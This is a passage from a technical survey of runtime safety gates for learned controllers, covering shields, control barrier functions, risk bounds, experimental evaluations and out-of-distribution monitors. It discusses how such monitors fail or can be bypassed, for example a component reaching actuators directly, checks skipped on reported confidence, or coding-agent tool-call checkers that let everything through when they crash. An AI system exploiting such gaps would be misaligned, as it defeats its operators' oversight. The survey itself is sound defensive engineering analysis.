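For the car, an engineer can work out the recoverable states by hand. When the system has finitely many states and the rules refer to sequences of events, an algorithm can do it. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) developed the method for hardware that can neither halt nor wait, and so cannot use Schneider's halting monitors or the edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues. Its example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield reads each output of the light's controller and immediately corrects any that would break a rule.

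After a shield corrects an output, the controller's later outputs may not follow from the corrected state. For example, if the controller turns both lights green and the shield changes both to red, the controller may continue from some other state. Bloem and colleagues therefore track every state from which the controller might be continuing, and compute shields that stop intervening within k steps of a violation. If the controller errs again during those k steps, the shield still enforces the rules, but its changes may no longer be small.

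Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the method to components that learn by trial and error. They treat safety as a game between the system and its environment. Each position g records how far the rules have progressed and the state of the environment model. At each turn the environment produces an observation l, the system responds with an action a, and the game moves to the position δ(g, l, a). The system wins if the game never reaches an unsafe position.

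The algorithm finds the winning region W, the positions from which the system can always win, by elimination. It begins with all safe positions, W₀. It then removes every position where the environment has some observation to which no action is a good answer:

W₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = { g in Wᵢ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) in Wᵢ }

Removing one position can make another hopeless, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing more drops out. What remains is W, and the shield allows

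shield(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) is in W }.

This set is never empty while the game is in W, so the shield always has at least one action to offer. The shield is also as permissive as the model allows, because every action it blocks leads to a position from which the environment could force a violation.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flow out. To limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The game has 602 positions. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could then flow in over three seconds with nothing flowing out. Below 4 litres it keeps the valve open, because up to 3 litres could drain during three seconds with the valve closed.

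Training a component behind a shield does not make it safe without the shield. If the learning algorithm credits an unsafe proposal with the reward from the safe action that replaced it, training does not discourage such proposals. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even punishing unsafe proposals does not guarantee that the component will stop making them. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

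The main practical limit is the size of the model, since every added feature multiplies the number of states. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) reduces the work by analysing, during the run, only the states the system could reach in the near future.

### Shields that accept some risk

A shield computed as a game blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In traffic, where another driver might do almost anything, it could end up blocking every action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the game with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. Let val(a) be the probability of an eventual violation if the system takes action a now and acts as safely as possible from then on. Let opt be the lowest such value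 among the available actions. Their δ-shield allows action a if

δ · val(a) ≤ opt.

With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 all actions do.

This rule limits the risk of each choice relative to the best alternative, but not the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 10% risk is unavoidable and the component has two opportunities to take a further 10% risk. Each time, taking it raises the lowest achievable risk from that point on from 10% to 19%, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both. A component that takes both has a 27.1% chance of a violation.

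Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. Suppose violations may happen in at most half of all runs, and a coin toss sends the system to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a harmless action and a harmful one that always causes a violation. A component that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, because it causes a violation in half of its runs. A component that takes it in both rooms always causes a violation. The shield observes only the room that the system has entered. If it allows the harmful action in both rooms, the component that takes it in both breaks the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with one of the acceptable components. This conflict does not arise for a shield that enforces absolute safety, because a component is then acceptable only if it never risks a violation in any room.

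Designers therefore have to give something up. One option is to keep an account of the risk taken so far. The incurred risk of a run is

Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · [Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)],

where Pr(hₖ) is the probability of reaching the k-th decision by the path the run has followed, V(sₖ) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state sₖ, and Q(sₖ, dₖ) is the lowest achievable after the component's choice dₖ. An "optimistic" shield lets choices through until this sum exceeds the permitted risk minus the unavoidable risk. It never blocks an acceptable component, but it allows the harmful action in both rooms, since each adds exactly ½ × 1 to the sum for its own run. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the room it cannot see. It blocks both actions, which keeps it safe at the price of many false blocks.

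Other shields fall between these two, allowing the harmful action in one room, chosen in advance, and blocking it in the other. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs of earlier runs, adding one permission at a time and checking after each addition that the worst component the shield allows stays within the limit. They also found that updating the shield between runs is safe, but updating it during a run can break the limit even if every version of the shield is safe. In the example, a shield that granted permission after the system had entered a room would allow the harmful action in whichever room that was.

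### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions adjust a command only as much as safety requires, which avoids an abrupt switch to a fallback. They suit systems that change continuously, such as vehicles, whereas methods based on a game need a finite list of positions. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed them in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), using cruise control and lane keeping as test cases.

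Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under command u. The safe set consists of the states where a smooth function h(x) is at least zero. The function h is a control barrier function if in every state some possible command satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where the left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as well. If α simply multiplies h by a constant, also written α, then h can never fall faster than exponential decay, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and it therefore never becomes negative.

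The filter takes the controller's command u_nom and solves a small optimisation problem, given in this form in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026):

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all possible commands u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in u. If the controller's command satisfies the constraints, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter returns the nearest command that satisfies them.

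For the car, let h = d − v²/16, where d is the distance to the obstacle, so that h is the distance left over after an emergency stop. The constraint then becomes

u ≤ −8 + 8αh/v.

With α = 10 per second, the acceleration limit at 20 m/s and 30 m is +12 m/s², so the filter allows the proposed 3 m/s². At 27 m the limit is 0, and the car holds its speed where Simplex would brake fully. With α = 5 the filter acts earlier and more gently, reducing the command to 2 m/s² at 30 m and to −4 m/s² at 27 m. When h reaches zero, the limit is full braking for any α.

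The theorem applies to continuous time, but the car updates its command every 0.1 s. At 27.76 m the filter with α = 10 would pass the full 3 m/s², although the exact calculation for a whole step gives a minimum of 27.77 m. The difference is 1 cm here, but it grows with the step length, so designers need a margin for it.

Choosing h is the difficult part. A natural rule for drivers is to stay at least one second behind the obstacle, which gives h = d − v. At 20 m and 20 m/s, h is zero and the constraint requires braking at 20 m/s², which the car cannot do. The quadratic program has no solution, because a car that obeys the one-second rule at that speed is already too close to stop. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance, for systems with linear equations, where such conflicts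 between safety and actuator limits can arise.

For complicated systems, engineers increasingly train a neural network to serve as h, which must then be verified itself. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that the number of checks needed to cover the whole state space with a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension and six dimensions, the grid has 10¹² points, compared with about 100 along a single path. Their monitor therefore verifies h during the run, only in the region the system could soon reach, and triggers the fallback if the check fails. Each check must finish before the next observation arrives.

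Like Simplex, a filter can worsen the controller's performance. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) considers controllers that provably bring the system to its target from any starting point. With a filter added, the same system may stop somewhere else, circle forever, or drift away without limit. For example, a robot with a wall between it and its target might stop at the wall because no small movement the filter allows would bring it nearer. It would be safe there but would never reach the target. Ames and colleagues explicitly put safety first in their cruise control, where the safe distance is a hard constraint and the desired speed is a soft one that gives way when the two conflict.

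### Guarantees that hold for any component

The classic proofs usually cover one proposal at a time from a controller whose state the gate can measure exactly. Wan and colleagues examine what still holds when the component can try repeatedly and the gate has only noisy measurements.

Suppose a gate tests each proposal separately, misses 5% of bad ones, and makes independent errors. The chance that at least one of k bad proposals gets through is then 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. If the errors are not independent, the chance for ten proposals can be anywhere from 5%, if the gate misses either all ten or none, to 50%, if it never misses more than one. This can happen without ill intent, because planners and language models normally try again after a rejection.

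The remedy is to certify the whole set of admissible actions at once. Before each decision the gate draws up a list of allowed actions, and it errs if the list contains any bad action. If the chance of that is 5%, it stays 5% whether the component makes ten attempts or a million, because every attempt is checked against the same list. Wan and colleagues prove that no weaker condition is enough. An action takes effect only if it is on the list, so a bad one can get through only if the list is faulty. Conversely, a hostile component with access to the true state would pick a bad action whenever the list contained one. The highest chance of a bad action across all components therefore equals the chance of a faulty list. Shields and barrier-function filters already work with whole sets of actions, so they meet this condition, provided the gate measures the state exactly and the model is right.

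When measurements are uncertain, the gate lists only actions that are acceptable in every state it cannot rule out. Suppose the car's sensor reads 28 m with an error of up to half a metre. Accelerating requires 27.77 m and holding speed requires 27 m. The true distance could be as short as 27.5 m, so the gate lists holding speed but not accelerating. Better sensors would let the gate list more actions at the same level of safety.

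For a run of T steps, the simplest form of the bound is

P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η,

where ᾱₜ limits the chance of a faulty list at step t, and η is the residual design risk, the chance that the safety argument for the fallback and the model is itself wrong. Sums of this kind grow quickly. At ten steps per second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so a risk of one in a million per step allows a total of 3.6%. A second form separates the sources of risk:

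P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the estimated set during the run, and εₜ is the chance that the gate makes a mistake in deriving its list from that set. If a fixed calculation produces the list, every εₜ is zero and the bound is Γ + η. Engineers have to estimate Γ for all measurements jointly, because thirteen independent estimates that each have a 95% chance of being correct are all correct only about half the time.

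The component does not appear in either form of the theorem, so engineers can replace it without redoing the calculation. However, the theorem is only a rule for adding up risks. It does not show how to find the acceptable actions or estimate η, which are the hardest parts for a complicated system.

A second theorem limits what any gate can achieve with poor information. Suppose the car is 36 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road but only 6 m/s² on a wet one. Accelerating for one step is safe on the dry road. On the wet road it would require 36.4 m. Let ᾱ be the largest acceptable chance of a faulty list on the wet road, and let β be the chance that the gate refuses to accelerate on the dry one. Let δ (unrelated to the δ of the shields) measure how well the sensors distinguish the two roads, from 0 if their readings look exactly alike to 1 if they never overlap.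 Then

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof is short. On the dry road, the gate lists acceleration with probability 1 − β. On the wet road, it may do so with probability at most ᾱ. The gate's output depends only on its readings, so the two probabilities cannot differ by more than δ. With δ = 0.2 and a tolerance ᾱ of 1%, any gate must therefore rule out acceleration at least 79% of the time on a perfectly dry road.

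The engineer can also avoid the choice if the operator keeps the car off wet roads, or if the gate lists only actions that are safe on both wet and dry roads. One example is holding speed, which needs 35.3 m even in the wet. If no action qualifies, the fallback takes over.

### What the proofs assume

The methods depend on their assumptions in different ways.

| Method | Model | Sensing | What happens after a rejection |
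|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Covers every state a command could lead to in one step | Full current state | A verified fallback takes over |
| Shield from a game | Covers everything the environment can do | The observations used in the game | The shield substitutes an action that stays in W |
| Probabilistic shield | Correct probabilities | Exact state, and for some shields the history | The shield restricts the component to the safest actions |
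| Barrier-function filter | Correct equations of motion | Full current state | The filter applies the nearest safe command, if one exists |
| Wan and colleagues | Wrong with probability at most η | Misleading with probability at most Γ | A certified fallback takes over |

A wrong model can void a guarantee without warning. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 m/s², a gate designed for 8 m/s² still allows the acceleration at 30 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s. The water-tank shield has to work only in environments that match its model, so the game counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the system. If the tank filled at 3 litres per second, the shield could end up in a position where it allows every action. Small errors are less serious for barrier functions. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016)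 gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. Engineers can allow for the enlargement by drawing the original boundary further from the obstacle.

Sensing errors have similar effects. If the obstacle is 27 m away and the sensor reads 28 m, a gate that treats the reading as exact will allow the acceleration that leads to the 3.5 m/s collision.

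All of these proofs also require that the component has no route around the gate. Wan and colleagues calculate that if the component can reach the actuator directly with probability p, the chance of a bad action is at least p times the rate at which the component proposes bad actions. A rule that skips the check when the component reports high confidence is also a route around the gate, since a faulty component may report high confidence every time.

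Finally, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the fallback and the switching rule execute correctly in every control cycle, and an operating system crash can stop both. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and suggests putting that controller on a separate chip that does not depend on the operating system.

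## Simulation, hardware and flight tests of gated controllers

A valid proof that a gate keeps a controller safe does not show how much of its job the controller still gets done, or what happens when the model behind the proof is only an estimate. Alshiekh and colleagues began with small examples such as the hot-water tank, and the shielding experiments of 2026 still use small simulated worlds, where experimenters can calculate the true risk of each action and let a controller fail thousands of times without causing harm.

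### Shields with a correct model

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers in two grid worlds that extend the MiniGrid software library. In one, the controller has to cross slippery tiles beside a lava field. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for sliding into the lava. One shield blocked every action whose risk of ever ending in lava exceeded 1%, and another used a threshold of 0.1%. Averaged over five runs, the shielded controllers earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded controller eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training despite the penalty.

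In the other world, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shield treated the opponent as hostile and allowed no avoidable risk of capture. Shielded controllers soon learned to reach the goal, while unshielded ones never learned to evade the opponent and their rewards stayed low. The shield improved performance as well as safety because the controller only had to learn the task.

These are close to ideal conditions for a shield. The software generates both the world and the shield's model from the same description, so the two match by construction. It also lists every state, which restricts the method to small worlds.

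Heck and colleagues also gave their shields exact models, but measured how much each shield interferes. They used a corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery tasks and a power manager that must serve requests before its battery runs out. In each, they tested a greedy controller that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random, each under three limits on the probability of a violation. The shields' results differed widely for the greedy controller in the smaller drone task, where at most 20% of runs may end in a violation.

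| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical, allows no avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield, additive version | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from logs, ignores history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The original δ-shield compares the risk of an action with the lowest achievable risk by ratio. Because the lowest achievable risk is zero in all four models, this version blocks every action that carries any risk. The additive version compares the two by subtraction, and it allowed too much risk. In the power-management task, it let the greedy controller fail in 47.9% of runs when the limit was 1%. The shields built from logs or during operation kept to the limits and were usually the most permissive of those that did.

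The shields still blocked acceptable behaviour. Without a shield, the timid controller violates the drone task's safety rule in only 1.4% of runs, so under a 20% limit an ideal shield would block none of its actions. The shield built from logs blocked 14.5% of them, and the classical shield blocked 44.6%. As the example of the two rooms showed, some interference is unavoidable. The share of allowed actions is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a shield could allow nine actions in ten and still block the one turn that leads to the customer.

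Computing time was not an obstacle at this scale. The slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second on one processor core, including simulation time.

### Shields that learn the risks

Outside a simulation, engineers seldom know the exact probabilities, but they can estimate them from data and give the shield a range for each. Suppose they estimate that an action leads to a crash with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it.

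Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built shields that improve while the controller trains. The shield is initially given the possible moves but not the probability of each outcome. It estimates these probabilities and, by default, updates them every 1,000 episodes. The researchers tested 21 configurations in five environments with between 202 and 2,000 states, and repeated each run 100 times. They compared the results with those from an unshielded controller and from a shield that had the true probabilities.

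In one environment, the controller earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The unshielded controller had the highest average reward, 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe even though training penalised crashes. With the default learned shield, about 4% of episodes were unsafe and the reward was 8.27. With a shield that used the true probabilities, a similar 4.5% of episodes were unsafe but the reward was 19.86, so having to estimate the risks reduced the reward by more than half.

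How far ahead the shield looks can matter more than how accurate its estimates are. In the crossroads environment, the controller chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose danger comes later, and follows it for 100 steps. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let it take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead prevented every violation, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

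The robust shield was not always the safer choice. In a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, the default shield was meant to keep the risk over the next 100 steps below 5%, yet 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. The controller had found an imperfect route early on and flew it often, so the estimates for that route became precise while the ranges for less familiar routes stayed wide. A shield that assumes the worst case then rates the familiar route as less risky, even if an unexplored one is safer. When no action met the threshold, which happened most of the time in this environment, the shield allowed the actions with the lowest estimated risk. Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In one environment, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%.

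The method also deliberately lets the controller pick at random from all actions, including those the shield would block, on 5% of training steps. Without these steps, the shield could not distinguish actions known to be risky from actions it had too little data on, and in two environments the controller missed better routes. A shield that learns this way therefore needs occasional unprotected actions, which are acceptable in a simulator but harder to justify on a road.

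Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by collecting the data first. They sample every action in every state of a simulator, up to 20,000 times each, and calculate ranges that together contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence. They then build the shield and train the controller behind it. They prove that, if the ranges are right, the controller stays within the permitted risk during and after training.

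The tests covered two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman. The robust shields met the safety requirement throughout. A shield that used single best estimates instead of ranges often earned high rewards but frequently violated the requirement when data were scarce. The robust shields were overcautious with few samples, but as samples accumulated, their performance approached that of a shield with the true model. With too few samples for one Pacman variant, the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

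The evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof, because the tests were small. The researchers trained with three random seeds and measured safety on 15 episodes. Even if none of those episodes had a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Running the controller without its gate

A controller trained behind a gate may be unsafe without it, because its training never included the consequences of the actions the gate blocked. For example, suppose a controller learns a value for every action, starting at zero, and receives a small penalty for each step. At a junction, it learns a value of −0.2 for the long way round. The gate always blocks the shortcut, which leads past a predator, so the shortcut's value stays at zero. The controller takes the long way while the gate is in place, but takes the shortcut once the gate is removed,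 because 0 is higher than −0.2.

When a shield replaces proposed actions, the controller can also be rewarded for unsafe proposals, as Alshiekh and colleagues noted, and Pranger and Könighofer warn that corrections can bias learning. The unprotected steps used by Brorholt and colleagues should reduce the problem, because their controller sometimes takes an action the shield would have blocked and receives the penalty. In the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the controller also decides how to divide the remaining risk budget among possible futures, so it is designed to work with its shield.

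Good results with a shield therefore come from the controller and shield together. To find out what the controller itself has learned, experimenters have to train it with and without the shield, then test each version both ways. The informative case is a controller trained with the shield and run without it. This can also happen accidentally in operation if the gate lets everything through when it crashes, as some scripts that check a coding agent's tool calls do by default.

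### A safer controller in a less safe vehicle

The share of accidents a gate prevents depends in turn on the mistakes its controller makes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that further training can make a controller safer on its own but the gated vehicle less safe.

One research team trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, a city-traffic simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. A separate monitor used lidar (laser range measurements) to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. Each saved version drove through 2,400 scenarios, which varied the route, the random seed and the amount of traffic. The team recorded each drive with the monitor off and then replayed it with the monitor on, so both measurements covered the same dangerous situations.

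Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed less often than the second in all traffic conditions, but with the monitor it crashed more often in all of them. The table gives crashes per kilometre.

| Traffic | Version 2 alone | Version 2 with monitor | Version 5 alone | Version 5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.29 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.130 | 0.32 | 0.147 |
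| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.173 | 0.51 | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.192 | 0.55 | 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, version 5 had 26% fewer crashes than version 2 when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more when both ran with it. The same monitor prevented 75% of version 2's crashes but only 60% of version 5's.

Suppose, for example, that a monitor catches every obstacle straight ahead and misses every obstacle that comes from the side. Over some distance, the old controller would hit 80 obstacles ahead and 20 from the side without the monitor, so it would crash 100 times without the monitor and 20 times with it. After more training, the new controller would hit 20 ahead and 30 from the side, so it would crash 50 times without the monitor and 30 times with it. The extra training therefore increases crashes with the monitor by half, even though it halves crashes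 without it.

Training makes the vehicle less safe only if it adds errors of the kind the monitor misses. If training had removed 60 frontal crashes and left the 20 side crashes unchanged, the monitor's success rate would have fallen from 80% to 50%, but the vehicle would still have crashed 20 times. In general, if the controller alone crashes at rate r and the monitor prevents a share c of those crashes, the vehicle crashes at rate r(1 − c). If training halves r, a monitor that used to prevent 80% of crashes must still prevent at least 60% for the vehicle to be as safe as before.

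An engineer who measured the monitor once and reused the figure would miss the change and, in the example, expect 50 × 20% = 10 crashes instead of the actual 30. Terrosi and colleagues found that this shortcut underestimates the crash rate of the gated version 5 by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions. They conclude that engineers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

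A guarantee that rests on a measured success rate no longer applies once someone retrains the component. The 75% figure in the driving test is an average over the particular mistakes of version 2, and a new version makes different mistakes. This is consistent with the result of Wan and colleagues that engineers can replace a component without redoing the safety argument, because their limit already covers the worst possible component.

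The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but the team makes no claim about how common it is. They followed a single training process, and even their best controller crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic without the monitor. Further training helped overall. With the monitor, the first version crashed 0.228 times per kilometre in normal traffic, compared with 0.125 for the fifth. The set-up also favoured the monitor, because it could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, so a false alarm could never cause a rear-end collision.

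### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Physical machines add delays, friction and sensor noise. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put neural controllers behind Simplex gates on two such machines. They ran the network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a crash or an attack in the network's virtual machine could not affect the fallback.

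Their first machine has a motor that must keep a pole upright on the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network trained in simulation balances the pole, and a simple linear controller is the fallback. The gate calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until it has fallen to 0.1. In the run the researchers describe, someone pushed the pole and the network drove it towards instability. The fallback stabilised the pole and later returned control to the network.

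The Simplex guarantee requires the gate to predict the state after the next command, but this gate tests only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the prediction, because the time limit was tight and their estimate of the recoverable region was conservative. They saw no failures in extensive experiments, which is reasonable evidence that the gate works on this pendulum, but the experiments did not test the gate described in the theorem.

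In 10,000 measurements, the round trip from the safe side to the network took up to 3.976 milliseconds, almost the whole 4-millisecond control cycle. The gate therefore also checks whether the network's output is fresh and treats late output as a fault.

The other machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through laboratory corridors. Its gate lowers the speed limit in steps as lidar shows obstacles getting closer, and finally stops the rover until a person releases it. When the researchers commanded nearly the top speed of 3 metres per second towards a wall, the rover stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the gate issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. They also imitated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more and the gate limited its speed in the bends, but the rover still completed the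 course.

The researchers gave the gate narrow side margins because the corridor was only about two metres wide and wider margins would have caused many false stops. They accepted narrow margins partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but their simulated attack raised that limit to 2 metres per second, so the original argument no longer applied. The rover still got through the run they report. They describe individual runs without giving the number of trials or the failure rate, so the work shows that such a gate can operate in time on real hardware but does not measure its reliability.

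### A gate that relies on a learned lane detector

A gate can keep a car safe yet make it almost useless by braking unnecessarily. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier design in which a gate detects obstacles with a lidar algorithm simple enough to verify. The algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. If the learned driving system misses an obstacle, the gate brakes. But the gate has no lane information, so it also brakes for a car parked safely in the next lane.

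Their new design lets the gate use the lane lines that the learned system detects. The gate brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest. The researchers tested it in CARLA by recording the learned system's commands on an empty road and replaying them with a parked obstacle present, as if the system had failed to detect it. They ran each combination of design and scenario ten times, for 60 runs in total.

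| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier gate | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gate with lane lines | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither gate let the car complete a route with the obstacle in its own lane, partly because the test ended once the car had stopped. In a separate simulator, the gate reported the missed obstacle to the route planner, which could then plan around it, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The two improvements have not yet run together in one vehicle.

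The improvement comes at a price that these tests could not measure. The gate now relies on the lane detector's inherited competence, and the researchers assumed in the tests that the lane lines were correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that this leaves the original guarantee intact, since it covered only missed obstacles, and a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. Their own formulas show what changes when both detectors fail. Let f₁ be the chance that faulty lane lines cause a failure directly, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so without a gate, and f₃ the chance that faulty lane lines mislead the gate. The probability of failure is then

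- f₁ with the earlier gate,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new gate, and
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no gate.

With invented values of 10%, 80% and 50%, these come to 10%, 46% and 82%. It is therefore crucial how often both detectors fail at once. The researchers call the two functions independent because neither uses the other's output, but in their test car the same neural network computes both from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or an unfamiliar road could impair both. The proof also assumes that obstacles do not move, although it still applies if they move away from the car.

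### What aviation guidance asks for

According to Bansal and colleagues, existing standards prohibit this use of learned outputs in a safety layer; they cite ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft software. Newer aviation guidance addresses learned components directly. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 and 2026 documents from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and 2024 documents from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It describes a pattern they share, in which an independently designed monitor checks the learned component, hard limits constrain it, and a person supervises.

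In late 2026 regulators were moving in this direction but had not finished the rules. Grosvenor and colleagues describe the regulators' documents as concept papers and roadmaps, and say that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard. Their reading deserves some caution because they work for a company that builds systems on this pattern. In September 2026 the FAA introduced its first AI system for managing airspace. The system supports existing tools, and air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

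No gated controller flew in any of the experiments described here, and establishing safety by testing alone would take a great deal of flying. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it fails less than 3/n times per hour. Showing fewer than one failure per million hours would take 3 million failure-free hours, or more than three years of continuous flight by 100 aircraft. If engineers retrained the controller during those years, the result of Terrosi and colleagues implies that they could not simply carry over the hours already flown.

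## Tests of whether a component is operating within its training conditions

Hours of safe flying or driving are evidence only about conditions similar to those in which the system ran. A network that judges distances well in light rain may misjudge them in a downpour. A gate can seldom check the network's answers directly, because the true distance is not available while the car is moving, but it can check whether the inputs differ in kind from the training data. This is called out-of-distribution detection.

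*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that monitors have to catch both sudden and slow changes. The lights may fail in a warehouse where a robot works, or the crops around a farm robot may grow taller. One camera image can reveal the lighting failure, but the crop growth may become apparent only after many slightly unusual images.

### From an unusual image to an alarm

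Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a monitor for a simulated emergency braking system. A neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller applies the brakes. They trained the distance network in the CARLA driving simulator with rain between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the monitor had to detect heavier rain.

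The test first gives each image a nonconformity score, a number that measures how much the image differs from the training data. One version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on images of light rain usually reconstructs other scenes less accurately, so the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction can serve as the score. Another version trains a network to map the training images close to a single point and uses a new image's distance from that point as the score.

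A score means little until the monitor compares it with the scores of ordinary images. Engineers therefore set aside a calibration set, images from the training conditions that the network did not learn from. The conformal p-value is the share of images at least as unusual as the new one. With 99 calibration images, and counting the new image as the hundredth,

p = (1 + number of calibration images with a score at least as high) / 100.

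An image stranger than all 99 gets a p-value of 0.01. Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the 1, so their formula can give a p-value of zero, which would make the next step divide by zero.

An alarm at every p-value of 0.05 or less would go off falsely about once a second at 20 images per second. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence in a martingale, which *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes as the capital of a bettor who gambles against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1, and in a simple version each image multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p. A p-value below 0.25 increases the capital and a higher one reduces it. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the average factor is

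∫₀¹ 0.5/√p dp = 1,

so the bettor cannot expect to make money. Cai and Koutsoukos use the general factor εp^(ε−1) and average the resulting capital over all values of ε between 0 and 1.

The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. A bettor in a fair game has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α, however long the game lasts (Ville's inequality). For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. In the following invented sequence, heavy rain begins with the fourth image.

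| Image | Rain | Calibration images at least as unusual | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | 63 of 99 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Light | 24 of 99 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Light | 80 of 99 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
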